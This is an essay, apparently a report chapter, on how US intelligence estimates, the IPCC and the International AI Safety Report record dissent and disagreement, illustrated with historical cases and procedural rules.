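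Dissents have gradually moved from the foot of the page into the main text. Dulles's two paragraphs in 1956 were an early example, though he wrote them to get out of an awkward position. In 2005, Carlin still described dissents as small type at the bottom of the page, but in 2011 the Congressional Research Service mentioned both footnotes and passages of text. A passage in the text is harder to miss and has room for reasons, which Carlin found footnotes often lacked. A good dissent should take the form "No, Y because", but limited space reduced many to "No, not X". A reader who knows only that an agency rejects a judgment cannot tell what evidence would settle the matter.

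### The missile gap, 1959 to 1960

In the late 1950s, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would soon have many more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The agencies had little direct evidence and disagreed about how fast the Soviets were building them. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented from a February 1960 estimate's view of Soviet aims, arguing that Soviet leaders wanted a decisive military advantage as soon as they could get it.

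The next estimate, in August 1960, gave three separate projections. The Army and Navy intelligence chiefs expected the Soviets to have about 50 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, while the CIA projected about 150 and the Air Force about 200. For mid-1963, the figures were about 200, 400 and 700, respectively.

The mean of the three projections for 1961 is about 133. A President who saw only that number would not have known that two of the three armed services expected fewer than half that many. Naming the services also helped readers judge the projections. The Air Force wanted money for its own bombers and missiles, and a large Soviet force would help it make the case. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, so they had a reason to prefer a low figure. Readers who knew this could ask each service for its evidence and allow for its interests.

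The Army and Navy estimates were the closest, but still much too high. By September 1961, the agencies had satellite photographs of much of the Soviet Union, and a new estimate put the number of launchers at 10 to 25, which was probably still too high. The Air Force dissented again and said about 50.

In this case, the dissents that predicted less danger were more accurate, and the one that predicted more danger was badly wrong. This does not show that low estimates are generally safer, and Kent concedes that estimates in the mid-1960s tended to understate Soviet strategic forces.

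### Cuba, September 1962

On 19 September 1962, the agencies issued an estimate on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. They judged it unlikely that the Soviets would put nuclear missiles on the island that could reach the United States. *Essence of Decision*, Graham Allison's history of the crisis, reports that the agency heads approved the estimate unanimously. Less than four weeks later, an American spy plane photographed the missile sites.

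John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, had disagreed. He suspected that the anti-aircraft missiles arriving in Cuba were there to protect something more important, such as nuclear missiles. He cabled his doubts to Washington from France, where he was on honeymoon when the estimate was approved. The deputy director chaired the meeting, and the estimate went out in McCone's name even though he did not believe its conclusion.

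Readers therefore learned that the agencies had considered the possibility, but not that the head of the CIA thought it was likely, or why. The rule that the estimate belongs to the Director works well when the Director is present to change the text, but it provided no obvious place for McCone's view when he was abroad. Other Directors have also kept their disagreements out of estimates. An earlier Congressional Research Service report quotes Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director, who wrote in 1987 that William Casey had more than once approved an estimate he disagreed with and given policymakers his own view separately.

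The mistake occurred even though there was time for the full process of research, drafting and review, Kent reports in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). He warns that similar evidence could lead to the same misjudgment again. The agencies were used to seeing the Soviets act cautiously abroad, and they all expected them to do so again. A dissent footnote appears only if someone with the right to dissent disagrees, so the lack of one is weak evidence that a judgment is sound.

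### The origins of COVID-19

In August 2021, the National Intelligence Council published a summary of the intelligence agencies' views on the origin of COVID-19. The agencies agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a biological weapon, but disagreed about how the first person caught it. Four agencies and the Council thought, with low confidence, that the most likely source was an infected animal. One agency, later identified as the FBI, had moderate confidence that the most likely cause was an accident connected with a laboratory. Analysts at three other agencies would not choose between the two explanations without more information.

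A merged judgment would probably have been "natural origin, low confidence". This would have hidden that the most confident agency had reached the opposite conclusion. It would also have either made three undecided agencies look like supporters of one side or left them out.

The summaries described each agency's position separately, so readers could see when a position changed. In early 2023, news organisations reported that the Energy Department, previously undecided, now favoured a laboratory accident as the explanation, with low confidence. That June, the Director of National Intelligence released a report confirming that the department and the FBI shared this conclusion for different reasons. The CIA was still undecided, but in January 2025 it announced that it too considered a research-related origin more likely, again with low confidence.

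Press reports attributed the CIA's change to a re-examination of existing evidence, not to new intelligence. The CIA had begun the review under its previous director, but it published the result within days of the arrival of a new director who had long favoured the laboratory explanation. Outsiders knew which agency had changed its position, but the public statement gave too few reasons for them to tell how much the change should affect their own views.

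Nobody has established where the virus came from, so we cannot say whether the FBI's original dissent was correct. Counting the agencies on each side does not help much, because they share many of the same sources and several have little expertise in virology.

### Venezuela, April 2025

In March 2025, President Trump used the Alien Enemies Act, a 1798 wartime law, to deport people whom the government accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The legal argument depended on the claim that Nicolás Maduro's government was directing the gang. On 7 April, the National Intelligence Council completed a memorandum assessing that claim.

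The memorandum was shorter than a full estimate but also gave the intelligence agencies' collective view. Such papers have become more important. CIA's *Change and Continuity* describes how the Council became the main source of analysis for meetings of senior officials after the 2004 reform. The U.S. Code counts both kinds of paper as Council products, but the requirement to include alternative views appears only in the clause on estimates.

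The agencies judged that Maduro's government probably had no policy of cooperating with the gang and was not directing its activities in the United States. The FBI agreed with most of this, but its analysts thought that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members migrate to the United States and using them as proxies there and in several other countries to destabilise those countries' governments. The memorandum attributed this view to reporting from the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security up to February 2024. It also cautioned that people in custody might invent links to the Venezuelan government in the hope of better treatment.

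The government released the memorandum in May after a Freedom of Information Act request. Readers could then see that the disagreement was narrow, since even the FBI accepted the main finding. A merged text might have exaggerated the dispute by saying that the agencies were divided over whether Venezuela controlled the gang. Leaving out the FBI's view would have hidden a possible role for individual officials. The released text contains too little of the FBI's evidence for an outsider to judge whether the dissent was right.

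Later that month, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, dismissed the Council's acting chair and deputy. Her office said it was removing politics from intelligence, while critics called the dismissals a punishment for the memorandum's conclusion. Gabbard also moved the Council from the CIA's headquarters to the Director's offices. The law on alternative views did not change, but the dismissed officials had been responsible for the main judgment, not the dissent. If officials can lose their posts over an unwelcome finding, they have a reason to soften it or to give more space to a dissent that their superiors prefer.

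### Why agencies dissent and why they stay silent

Kent gives many examples of dissents that served the dissenter's budget interests. When the Air Force was seeking money to develop a nuclear-powered aircraft, it dissented from any suggestion that the Soviets had little interest in one. It also expected the Soviets to build many more heavy bombers when it wanted a large bomber fleet of its own. The Army rejected an estimate that the Soviets probably would not fight a long conventional war without using nuclear weapons. If the estimate was right, the United States had less need for a large army.

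Agencies also dissented to defend their reputations and policies. During the Vietnam War, the Navy was trying to stop North Vietnam from moving supplies south by sea. According to the Navy's own records, nothing got through. It dissented whenever an estimate suggested that some boats did, even though large quantities of supplies were turning up near the coast. State Department representatives sometimes objected because a finding was awkward for a policy the department supported.

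Kent did not think that all of these people were cynical. Army officers had spent their careers believing that the country's safety depended on a strong army, and their dissents often reflected that belief. A dissent from someone with an interest in the answer can still be right, but the reasons given for it matter more, because readers can check an argument about bomber production without deciding whether the Air Force is sincere.

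Some dissents were based on very little evidence. One estimate included a prediction of what a developing country would do in a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. The text said that the country would almost certainly not side with the Soviets by choice, but one agency head thought that it probably would. Kent admits that neither side had much more than a feeling to go on. Recording both views was honest but gave the reader little help.

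Other disagreements were never recorded. Carlin compares a footnote to an unpleasant noise at a banquet. Analysts are often happy to dissent, but their superiors worry about appearing to challenge the whole intelligence community and wonder whether the point is worth the trouble. Some agencies keep quiet and hope that the State Department's bureau, which has a reputation for dissenting, will dissent for them. The Sun Journal reports that James Clapper, as Director of National Intelligence, called disputes between agencies uncommon but absolutely necessary. Carlin thinks analysts rarely agree about anything and would expect many more footnotes than there are.

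Carlin also hints at a way to remove a dissent without answering it. After an agency writes its footnote, someone changes the main text so that the footnote no longer makes sense. The agency then has to withdraw the footnote at the final meeting, even though it still disagrees. A simple safeguard would be to let dissenters revise their footnotes whenever the text they object to changes.

Readers can miss a dissent. Many officials read only the conclusions, which is why Kent's dissenter wanted a long footnote at the front. Others see only a summary. In October 2002, the classified estimate on Iraq's weapons included a long dissent by the State Department, but the government left it out of the white paper it released to the public a few days later. The Congressional Research Service notes that public summaries lose some of the nuances of classified judgments, and warns that people in a political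 debate may pick out whichever view suits them.

Officials also get much of their information from short daily reports. In 2005, a presidential commission argued that these should also include sharp disagreements and the reasons for them. Carlin wrote that April that ideas like the commission's proposal to flag disagreements clearly came up from time to time and rarely seemed to work.

The four cases here cannot show how often dissenters turn out to be right, because they are famous and involved unusually important disputes. In the late 1950s, Kent's office tried to measure the accuracy of the estimates themselves, spending almost three years comparing about a hundred old estimates with later events. This worked fairly well for things like economic growth and the dates when new weapons would enter service. For less tangible subjects, the office could often compare an old estimate only with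 a newer one, and the agency heads let the project lapse. Kent also quotes a colleague's warning that a high overall score would mean little, because most of the judgments in the estimates were too easy.

The office had a similar experience with lists of what it did not know. It wrote the first in 1952, after an estimate on China showed how little the agencies knew about the Chinese economy, and that list led to useful research. The lists became what Kent calls a "perfunctory weekly nuisance" once the agency heads required one for every estimate and the same gaps kept appearing.

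Marchio, who spent years evaluating the quality of analysis for the Director of National Intelligence, finds in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (2026) that such efforts have often faded away. Marchio traces many of the reforms made after 2004 to experiments in the 1970s, including formal quality reviews and the use of devil's advocates, who argue against the prevailing view. Many of those experiments disappeared, and the agencies had to rediscover them decades later. Directive 203 now requires every agency to review its own work regularly against the common standards. Those reviews can check whether an estimate included a disagreement, but finding out who was right requires going back to the dissent years later.

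## How the IPCC grades agreement and handles objections

Unlike the head of a US intelligence agency, a scientist who helps write an IPCC report has no right to reject a judgment in a footnote. The hundreds of scientists who volunteer for each assessment are supposed to describe the disagreements they find in published research and rate how far that research agrees. Only the IPCC's member governments, whose delegates approve the summary line by line, can ask to have an objection recorded.

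Three working groups write the main reports, on the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways to limit it. Each report has more than 1,000 pages of chapters and a Summary for Policymakers of about 30 pages. Governments accept the chapters as a whole, without debating each line. *The Politics of Approval*, a study of how governments shape the summaries, reports that IPCC authors expect only reviewers, colleagues and students to read a full chapter. Ministers may therefore never see a disagreement that appears only in a chapter.

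### What authors must say about differing views

The IPCC's *Procedures for the Preparation, Review, Acceptance, Adoption, Approval and Publication* (2013) requires lead authors to "clearly identify disparate views for which there is significant scientific or technical support" and to give the arguments for them. It does not define "significant", so the lead authors decide which minority views qualify. In intelligence estimates, by contrast, an agency can dissent on little more than a feeling. The IPCC rule keeps out objections with no research behind them, but it can also keep out a new idea that few people have studied yet.

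Each chapter has two to four Review Editors, who did not write or review it. They make sure that authors consider every substantive comment and that the text reflects genuine controversies. Leclerc, in *Procedures*, traces the role to 1996, when critics accused some authors of deliberately undermining sceptical views in the second assessment. In 2010, after a bad error about melting Himalayan glaciers came to light, outside reviewers urged the IPCC to ensure that Review Editors used their full authority. The IPCC (2011) responded with new guidance for them and raised the maximum per chapter to four because of their workload.

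The IPCC also publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' replies once governments have accepted a report. A reviewer's objection therefore stays on record with the reply, even if the authors changed nothing. This record is much fuller than a footnote but hard to use. The 2021 report on physical science drew 78,007 comments, and the files don't separate serious scientific disputes from punctuation corrections.

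### The grid of evidence and agreement

IPCC authors rate the evidence and agreement behind a finding on a three-by-three grid from the *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010). They rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and agreement as low, medium or high. Confidence in the finding increases with both, on a scale of very low, low, medium, high and very high.

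The guidance also covers what authors should report for most of the combinations:

| | Limited evidence | Medium evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreement | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise both ratings | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise both ratings | Confidence or a probability |
| Medium agreement | No specific rule | No specific rule | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise both ratings |
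| Low agreement | Both ratings only | No specific rule | Confidence or a probability if possible, otherwise both ratings |

Two author teams could put a finding in the same cell of the grid and give it different confidence levels, as long as confidence generally rises with evidence and agreement. The IPCC uses separate terms for probability, in which "likely" means a chance of at least 66% and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. Authors should normally give a probability without a confidence level only if they have high or very high confidence in it.

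For example, the IPCC has to rate the disputed idea that collapsing ice cliffs could greatly speed up Antarctic ice loss this century. Floating ice shelves hold back the glaciers behind them. If warming destroys a shelf, it could expose an ice cliff so tall that it collapses under its own weight, exposing another cliff behind it, and so on.

The IPCC first assesses the evidence for ice-cliff collapse. It rates this evidence as limited because, although the physics is plausible, nobody has observed a large part of an ice sheet collapse this way, and few models include the process. It then compares the studies. In 2016, Robert DeConto and David Pollard published a model in which Antarctica raised sea level by more than a metre by 2100 if emissions stayed high, partly through cliff collapse. In 2019, Tamsin Edwards and colleagues found that the model could reproduce past sea levels without cliff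 collapse, in which case future losses were much smaller. The IPCC therefore rates agreement as low.

The finding belongs in the bottom left cell, where authors should report its evidence and agreement ratings without a confidence level. The IPCC's 2021 report described low agreement about the mechanism and limited evidence that it has ever occurred, but it also used the label "low confidence". Mastrandrea and colleagues reserve that label for areas of major concern, which seem to include several metres of possible sea-level rise. They also ask authors who use the label to explain why they are presenting the finding.

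### What the ratings leave out

A reader who sees only "low confidence" does not learn that DeConto and Pollard disagree with Edwards and colleagues about whether ice-cliff collapse is needed to explain past ice loss, or what observation might settle the disagreement.

"Low agreement" can describe different patterns of disagreement. IPCC authors would give that rating if five studies projected 10 centimetres of sea-level rise from Antarctica and five projected a metre, and also if the ten studies were spread evenly between those figures. When the studies form two groups, a planner should ask what divides them and whether anyone can test it, but when they are evenly spread, there may be no single question to test.

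Combining the two ratings into a confidence level loses more information, because "medium confidence" can describe a finding with plenty of good studies that conflict or one with a few studies that all agree. Only the first involves disagreement among experts, and the second may just need more research.

The agreement rating describes the published literature, so it does not record disagreement within the author team. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an individual assessment before the discussion, but they do not ask the team to keep or publish these notes. In 2014, the economist Richard Tol withdrew from the team writing the summary on impacts because he thought the draft was too alarmist. Readers of the finished summary would not know that one of the lead authors had objected.

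The main remedy is what the guidance calls a traceable account, a passage in the chapter explaining how the authors judged the evidence and agreement. Findings in the summary cite the relevant chapter sections, so a determined reader can usually find the dispute.

### How consistently authors use the scale

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, asked scientists working on the sixth assessment to assign a confidence level to seven of the nine combinations of evidence and agreement. More than 200 people rated each combination. On average, the confidence they assigned rose with both evidence and agreement, as it should, but it depended more on evidence. Kause and colleagues suggest this may be because the guidance lists several ways to judge evidence but gives little advice on judging agreement.

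Only 12% declined to give a confidence level for limited evidence with low agreement, even though the guidance calls for the two ratings alone in that case. For robust evidence with low agreement, where the research is plentiful but contradictory, 14% declined. Some authors dislike converting the ratings at all. One told the researchers that evidence and agreement could not be "squashed into a single confidence statement".

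Use of the guidance also varied by field. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with about half of the engineers, life scientists and social scientists. One respondent said that the social sciences often need to set out different perspectives, and asked, "What is the likelihood that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things?" A confidence level is a poor way to describe this disagreement, which is about how to model the world.

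The survey has weaknesses, since many people skipped questions and a substantial number of respondents may have been new to the IPCC. Still, these were the people responsible for applying the scale, and they did not all apply it the same way.

The IPCC's summaries for policymakers also tend to leave out the agreement ratings. The IPCC published three special reports in 2018 and 2019, on 1.5°C of warming, on land, and on the oceans and frozen regions. Their chapters often rated evidence and agreement separately. These separate ratings made up none of the uncertainty terms in the first report's summary, 1.5% in the second's and 0.5% in the third's. Nearly all the rest were confidence levels.

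Low-confidence findings were mostly left out of the summaries too. Scientists who wrote the land and ocean reports said in interviews that a summary had little space and that governments would ask why they were hearing about things nobody was sure of. This is a sensible way to choose most findings, but it makes the science look more settled in the summary than in the chapters. That is a particular problem when a poorly understood outcome would also be the most damaging.

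### How governments approve the summary

Approval usually takes about a week. A sentence from the draft appears on a screen, delegates comment, and the authors suggest wording that stays consistent with the chapters. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet the authors at the back of the room or in a corridor. A larger dispute goes to a contact group, led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. De Pryck explains in *Governmental Approval* that governments cannot in practice change a statement without the authors' consent, because the IPCC would face severe criticism if they did. However, the authors are under strong pressure to compromise.

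The IPCC's governing principles (2013) require its members to make every effort to reach consensus. When they cannot agree on a report, Principle 10(b) requires that "differing views shall be explained and, upon request, recorded". Views on scientific, technical or socio-economic matters belong in the scientific document itself. Views on policy or procedure belong in the report of the meeting, which far fewer people read.

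The phrase "as appropriate in the context" qualifies both parts of the rule, which leaves room to argue about where an objection should go. De Pryck reports that delegates are reluctant to see their country named in a summary and generally ask for their reservations to go in the minutes, which are less visible.

A government that raises no objection may still disagree. *The Politics of Approval* examines records of the approval sessions for the three main reports of the sixth assessment. Of the 100 or so governments that usually attend, only about 30 participated actively. The European Union and its members, India, Saudi Arabia and the United States made 59% of the recorded interventions. Most countries that have attended sessions to approve an assessment's final synthesis sent one delegate on average, and one person cannot be in the main hall and a contact group at the same time.

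### Objections on record and findings removed

The 2007 summary on limiting climate change contains a rare footnote recording a government's dissent. The text stated that nuclear power could supply 18% of the world's electricity in 2030 if the price of carbon rose to as much as $50 a tonne, although safety, weapons proliferation and waste remained constraints. The footnote reads, "Austria could not agree with this statement." Austria opposes nuclear power, but the footnote does not explain whether Austria rejected the 18% figure, the economics behind it or the description of the risks. Carlin criticized dissents in intelligence estimates that likewise reject a judgment without giving a reason.

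In 2018, the United States recorded its reservations in the meeting report instead. It approved the summary on 1.5°C of warming, but added a statement that approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". According to De Pryck, the United States joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report at UN climate talks later that year. Someone who read only the summary would have had no warning of this. The statement also did not identify which findings the US government rejected, so scientists had nothing specific to answer.

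More often, governments agree to remove the disputed material. In 2014, the draft summary on limiting climate change included graphs of emissions by country income group, which showed how quickly emissions were growing in middle-income countries. Governments were then negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, and several did not want the IPCC to endorse a way of grouping countries that might affect their obligations. The final summary left out the graphs, but the longer technical summary and the chapters kept them.

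Delegates at the same session also disputed text about how well the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, had worked. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international cooperation, complained afterwards that governments had treated any text that conflicted with their negotiating positions as unacceptable. These disputes were mainly about how the findings would be used politically. Removing the findings hid both the evidence and the governments' objections to it.

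Authors can resist governments' changes to the text. Later in 2014, governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the report that combined the work of all three working groups, and the authors threatened to resign. De Pryck quotes one of them, the philosopher John Broome, who recalled that the threat made the delegates "suddenly more cooperative". The two sides agreed on a text the next day. The threat worked because the IPCC needed its authors, but threatening to resign over one paragraph is an extreme step.

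### Disputes in the seventh assessment

The IPCC is now working on its seventh assessment, and the first summary of the cycle, for a special report on cities, is due for approval in 2027. Governments have disagreed over what the reports should cover and when they should come out. At Hangzhou in February 2025, they agreed on outlines for the three main reports but not on a timetable. European countries and small island states, among others, wanted the reports finished in time for a UN review of global climate action in 2028. India, Saudi Arabia and others argued that a faster schedule would leave developing countries too little time to contribute research and review drafts. Governments met again in Lima that October but still did not agree on a timetable.

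Governments at Hangzhou also could not agree on whether a planned report on measuring carbon removal should cover methods that take carbon dioxide out of seawater. A dispute like this can shape an assessment before any author rates a finding, because if a topic is left out of the outline, the report will have no statement about it for anyone to object to.

These disagreements are mostly about procedure, so under the IPCC's principles they belong in the meeting reports. The principles also provide for breaking a procedural deadlock under the rules of the World Meteorological Organization, which allow votes, but the governments have kept looking for consensus.

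The United States sent no delegation to Hangzhou, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the country's withdrawal from the IPCC. Once it has left, the US government cannot block a sentence in the summary or ask for a footnote. American scientists can still take part through other organisations, and a group of US universities nominated authors in 2025. Their research and disagreements can therefore still appear in the chapters.

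### The missing ice in the sea-level projections

The IPCC's treatment of ice sheets has changed a good deal since 2007, when its projected sea-level range excluded any acceleration in rapid ice flow.

| Report | Projected rise by about 2100 | What it adds about rapid ice loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 9–88 cm | Considers a major West Antarctic contribution very unlikely this century |
| 2007 | 18–59 cm | Might add 10–20 cm to the upper figures, with larger amounts possible |
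| 2013 | 52–98 cm with very high emissions | Might add up to several tenths of a metre |
| 2021 | 63–101 cm with very high emissions | A rise approaching 2 metres is possible, with low confidence |

The rows are not fully comparable. The first two ranges cover many emissions scenarios, while the last two cover only the highest. The IPCC also said in 2007 that its range would have been similar to the 2001 range if both reports had treated uncertainty the same way and used the same dates. Leaving out fast-moving ice therefore does not fully explain the fall in the top figure from 88 to 59 centimetres.

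The evidence had changed between those two reports. In 2002, the Larsen B ice shelf in Antarctica broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. When the IPCC wrote the 2007 report, it therefore had good reason to doubt the earlier, reassuring view of West Antarctica, but it had no agreed projection to replace it.

O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to study why the IPCC gave no prediction for West Antarctica. They found that new information was only part of the reason. The way the IPCC chose people for the writing groups, and the way those people worked together, also made it too difficult to agree on a range of possible futures. The 2001 report had a chapter on sea level, while the 2007 report split the subject between several chapters. This suggests that an assessment can leave out a minority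 view, or even an entire outcome, without anyone deciding to suppress it.

The scientists who defended the 2007 report in *Science* were right that its summary mentioned the possible extra rise and explained that the authors knew too little to give an upper limit. But someone designing a sea wall needs a number, and the only complete range the report gave stopped at 59 centimetres.

Oppenheimer, who had been a lead author of several IPCC reports, and his colleagues argued that governments had needed consensus while the basic science was establishing its credibility, but that by 2007 it was at least as important for them to understand the extreme possibilities. The 2010 guidance moved in this direction by encouraging authors to report unlikely but severe outcomes, with numbers where possible and descriptions otherwise.

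### Asking the ice-sheet experts

Researchers can also question experts directly when models leave out an important process. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall did this for the ice sheets in a 2013 study, using Cooke's method, which weights experts by their answers to test questions. *Respectability looming for expert judgment* (Resources, 2016) credits the method with easing scientists' suspicion of such studies.

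Bamber and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in 2019, with 22 specialists in two groups, one in the United States and one in Europe. The experts estimated how much the Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets would add to sea level if the world warmed by 2°C or 5°C by 2100.

With 2°C of warming, the combined median for the ice sheets was 26 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 81. With 5°C, the median was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178. After adding other causes, such as the expansion of warming seawater, the researchers estimated a 90% chance that the total rise in the hotter case would be between 62 and 238 centimetres. The upper figure was more than twice the top of the IPCC's 2013 range.

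These estimates are pooled, so they do not show whether the experts formed separate camps. They do include the possibility of a very large rise, which the 2007 range left out. The method is also limited because experts can do well on test questions about ice and still be wrong about a process that nobody has observed.

### Two projections in 2021

For its 2021 report, the IPCC produced two sets of sea-level projections. The main set included only processes that the IPCC understood well enough to have at least medium confidence in the result. With very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100. The other set also drew on the study by Bamber and colleagues and on a model in which ice cliffs collapse. For the same emissions and date, it gave a range of 63 to 160 centimetres, in which the IPCC had low confidence.

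The summary stated that a sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100, and 5 metres by 2150, could not be ruled out with very high emissions. A figure in the summary shows this possibility as a dashed line well above the main projection. The chapter explains the chain of events that could cause such a rise, including the early loss of Antarctic ice shelves and faster melting in Greenland. Scientists can therefore watch for these changes to judge which future is more likely.

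Planners can use the two projections for different decisions. A town replacing a car park by the sea might plan for the main range, because a mistake would be cheap to fix. The owner of a nuclear power station on the same coast should check what would happen with 2 metres of rise. A city could also build a sea wall for 1 metre, on foundations strong enough to support a taller wall later. It would then pay to raise the wall only if the ice sheets began to behave as in the low-confidence projection.

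Before 2021, planners who wanted a high figure for sea-level rise had to find their own. In 2009, British government scientists produced an extreme scenario of 93 centimetres to 1.9 metres by 2100 for testing coastal plans. After the IPCC's 2021 report, US agencies used its projections to build five national scenarios, from 30 centimetres to 2 metres. California had published an extreme scenario of about 3 metres in 2018, partly because of DeConto and Pollard's work. Its 2024 guidance dropped that scenario and used a high figure of about 2 metres. The IPCC helped these planners avoid ignoring or exaggerating the disputed outcome by publishing it with its reasons.

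Some readers may still take "low confidence" to mean "unlikely". Even the scientists surveyed by Kause and colleagues had trouble separating confidence from probability. Half of the probability ranges they gave for "likely" fell within the official limits when the statement had high confidence, but only 18% did when it had medium confidence.

The dispute about ice cliffs has continued. In 2024, Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues used three ice-sheet models to simulate Thwaites Glacier, one of the most vulnerable parts of West Antarctica. They found that the glacier would probably not collapse through this process in the 21st century, even if it lost its floating ice shelf immediately. Because the IPCC kept its two sets of projections separate, future authors can revise the high one without working out how much the disputed process affected the main range.

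### The case for a consensus summary

Supporters of line-by-line approval think it gives governments a stake in the science. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told world leaders in 2009 that their governments had approved the latest report and so had "full ownership of its contents". Negotiators at UN climate talks generally expect one another not to reopen findings that all their governments have approved. Campaigners have used the summaries as evidence in court, and other international assessments have copied the process.

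Approval can also improve the text. De Pryck finds that some government comments are politically motivated, but most make the summary clearer, and delegates sometimes provide a useful check on authors' abstract language. The chapters limit how governments can change the summary, because every statement in it must be consistent with them. A vague sentence that all governments accept may also be more useful in a negotiation than a precise one that half of them reject.

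Giving objections more space would have drawbacks. During the approval of a 1995 summary, the Saudi delegation repeatedly objected to the text while exchanging notes with the head of an industry lobby group that opposed action on climate change. An automatic right to a long dissent would have given their campaign a place in the IPCC's most widely read document. Opponents can also misuse honest statements of uncertainty, and one author complained to Kause and colleagues that people often used such statements to dismiss the IPCC's findings completely.

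These are good reasons to require evidence for a dissent and to identify the government that makes it. They do not justify leaving out a severe outcome that a substantial number of specialists consider possible. Delegates approved the 2021 summary with the 2-metre sea-level warning in it, which suggests that the IPCC can include such an outcome without losing governments' support. No government had to be named in a footnote, and the authors did not have to agree on how likely the outcome was.

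Including country groupings or judgments about treaties is harder, because governments care how others will use the findings. Some researchers have suggested drawing more attention to the chapters and technical summaries, which governments do not edit line by line. Others would assess the most political questions in a separate process, outside government control. Either approach would make disputed findings easier to publish, but governments could more easily ignore findings they had not approved.

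## How international AI assessments report disagreement

The chair of the International AI Safety Report has the final say over its text, much as the Director does over an intelligence estimate. Like an IPCC summary, the report also goes to people chosen by governments, who can ask for their objections to be printed. At a summit in Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments agreed to support the report. Three months later, the UK government published the rules for writing it in *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short list of principles and procedures.

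### The 2024 procedures

Paragraph 8 covers disagreement among scientists in general. The writers should make clear what experts agree on, report "where and why" they disagree, and describe both sides fairly. Stating that experts disagree without explaining why would not satisfy the rule.

Governments nominate the members of the Expert Advisory Panel, and paragraphs 31 to 33 cover disagreement among them. The chair, Yoshua Bengio, and the secretariat first try to get the panel to agree on the content. If the panel does not reach agreement in its meetings, the chair decides. The panel then sees a near-final version, and members who still disagree can have their view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

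Under the procedures, only panel members, such as an official from the US Department of Commerce, can add a footnote. The scientists who write the report and the senior advisers who guide them cannot, although some of them hold sharply opposed views. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has long warned that people could lose control of AI, while Arvind Narayanan of Princeton regards it as a more ordinary technology. Both have advised on every edition.

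The procedures do not specify who words a note, how long it can be or whether the writers must answer it. Unlike the IPCC's rules, they do not require anyone to publish reviewers' comments. An objection that the writers settle or reject during drafting therefore leaves no public record unless the panel member asks for a note at the end.

### Ireland's two notes

The panel could first use this right in May 2024, when *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented interim findings. A page near the end, headed "Differing views", contains two notes, both from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, one of the panel's 32 members.

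In the first note, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative" and warned that readers might conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, which could reduce the report's influence on policymakers. In the second note, Seoighe called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Seoighe also asked for future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the supply of information, and to cover regulation as well as technical remedies.

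The first note is about how the wording might affect readers, and the second is about what the assessment should cover. Neither rejects a particular finding, so they are dissents only in a loose sense. Both are written in the third person ("Noted concern that..."), so it is unclear whether Seoighe or the secretariat chose the words. They are still specific enough for a reader to check what happened next.

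The next edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), opens with a new reassurance that AI is helpful most of the time and in most applications, a small step towards Seoighe's first request. The 2026 edition moved away from the second. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks from the most advanced AI, dropped subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright, and left broader concerns, including human rights, to other assessments. The procedures did not require a reply to Seoighe, so readers cannot tell whether the notes influenced either decision.

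### Later editions

The contents lists of the January 2025 and February 2026 editions have no "Differing views" page. The practice may not have ended, because a panel member's objection could also appear in a footnote.

The rules for the two editions may also differ. The 2024 procedures applied to both the interim report and the full report that followed it, so panel members could still ask for a note of dissent in January 2025. The procedures called for a review before any further report. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) page, last updated in July 2025, still mentions the option of noting dissenting views. Its list of updates records a change to the panel's membership but not to the procedures.

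The page may be missing for several reasons. The writers had more time for the full report than for the interim one, and may have changed enough of the text to satisfy everyone. Officials may not have wanted their country named beside an objection, as they often don't at the IPCC. Panel members may also have seen less need to object, since the 2026 edition describes their contribution as "technical feedback only".

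The disclaimers also reduce the need for dissent, since it is hard to dissent from a judgment that nobody has formally adopted. In 2024 and 2025, they said the report did not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any government that supported it. In 2026, the wording changed to "does not necessarily" represent them. A panel member who stays silent has not endorsed anything, whereas the head of an intelligence agency who took no footnote had accepted the estimate.

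### The United States leaves the panel

An official from the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the interim report and the January 2025 edition. The UK government's July 2025 list of the *International AI Safety Report* panel still included Abby Warren, an American lawyer at the same department. The United States is the only country from the 2025 panel missing from the February 2026 edition's list, so *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) counts 29 nominating nations instead of 30.

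Bengio told *Time* magazine that the US government had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. Readers cannot tell from its absence which findings it rejected, if any. It may have disagreed with the section on loss of control, or it may have accepted the science but objected to international reports of this kind. Readers would have learned more from a two-sentence note like Seoighe's. The government's reasons would have been especially useful because most of the leading AI developers are based in the US.

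### Testing whether a passage names a crux

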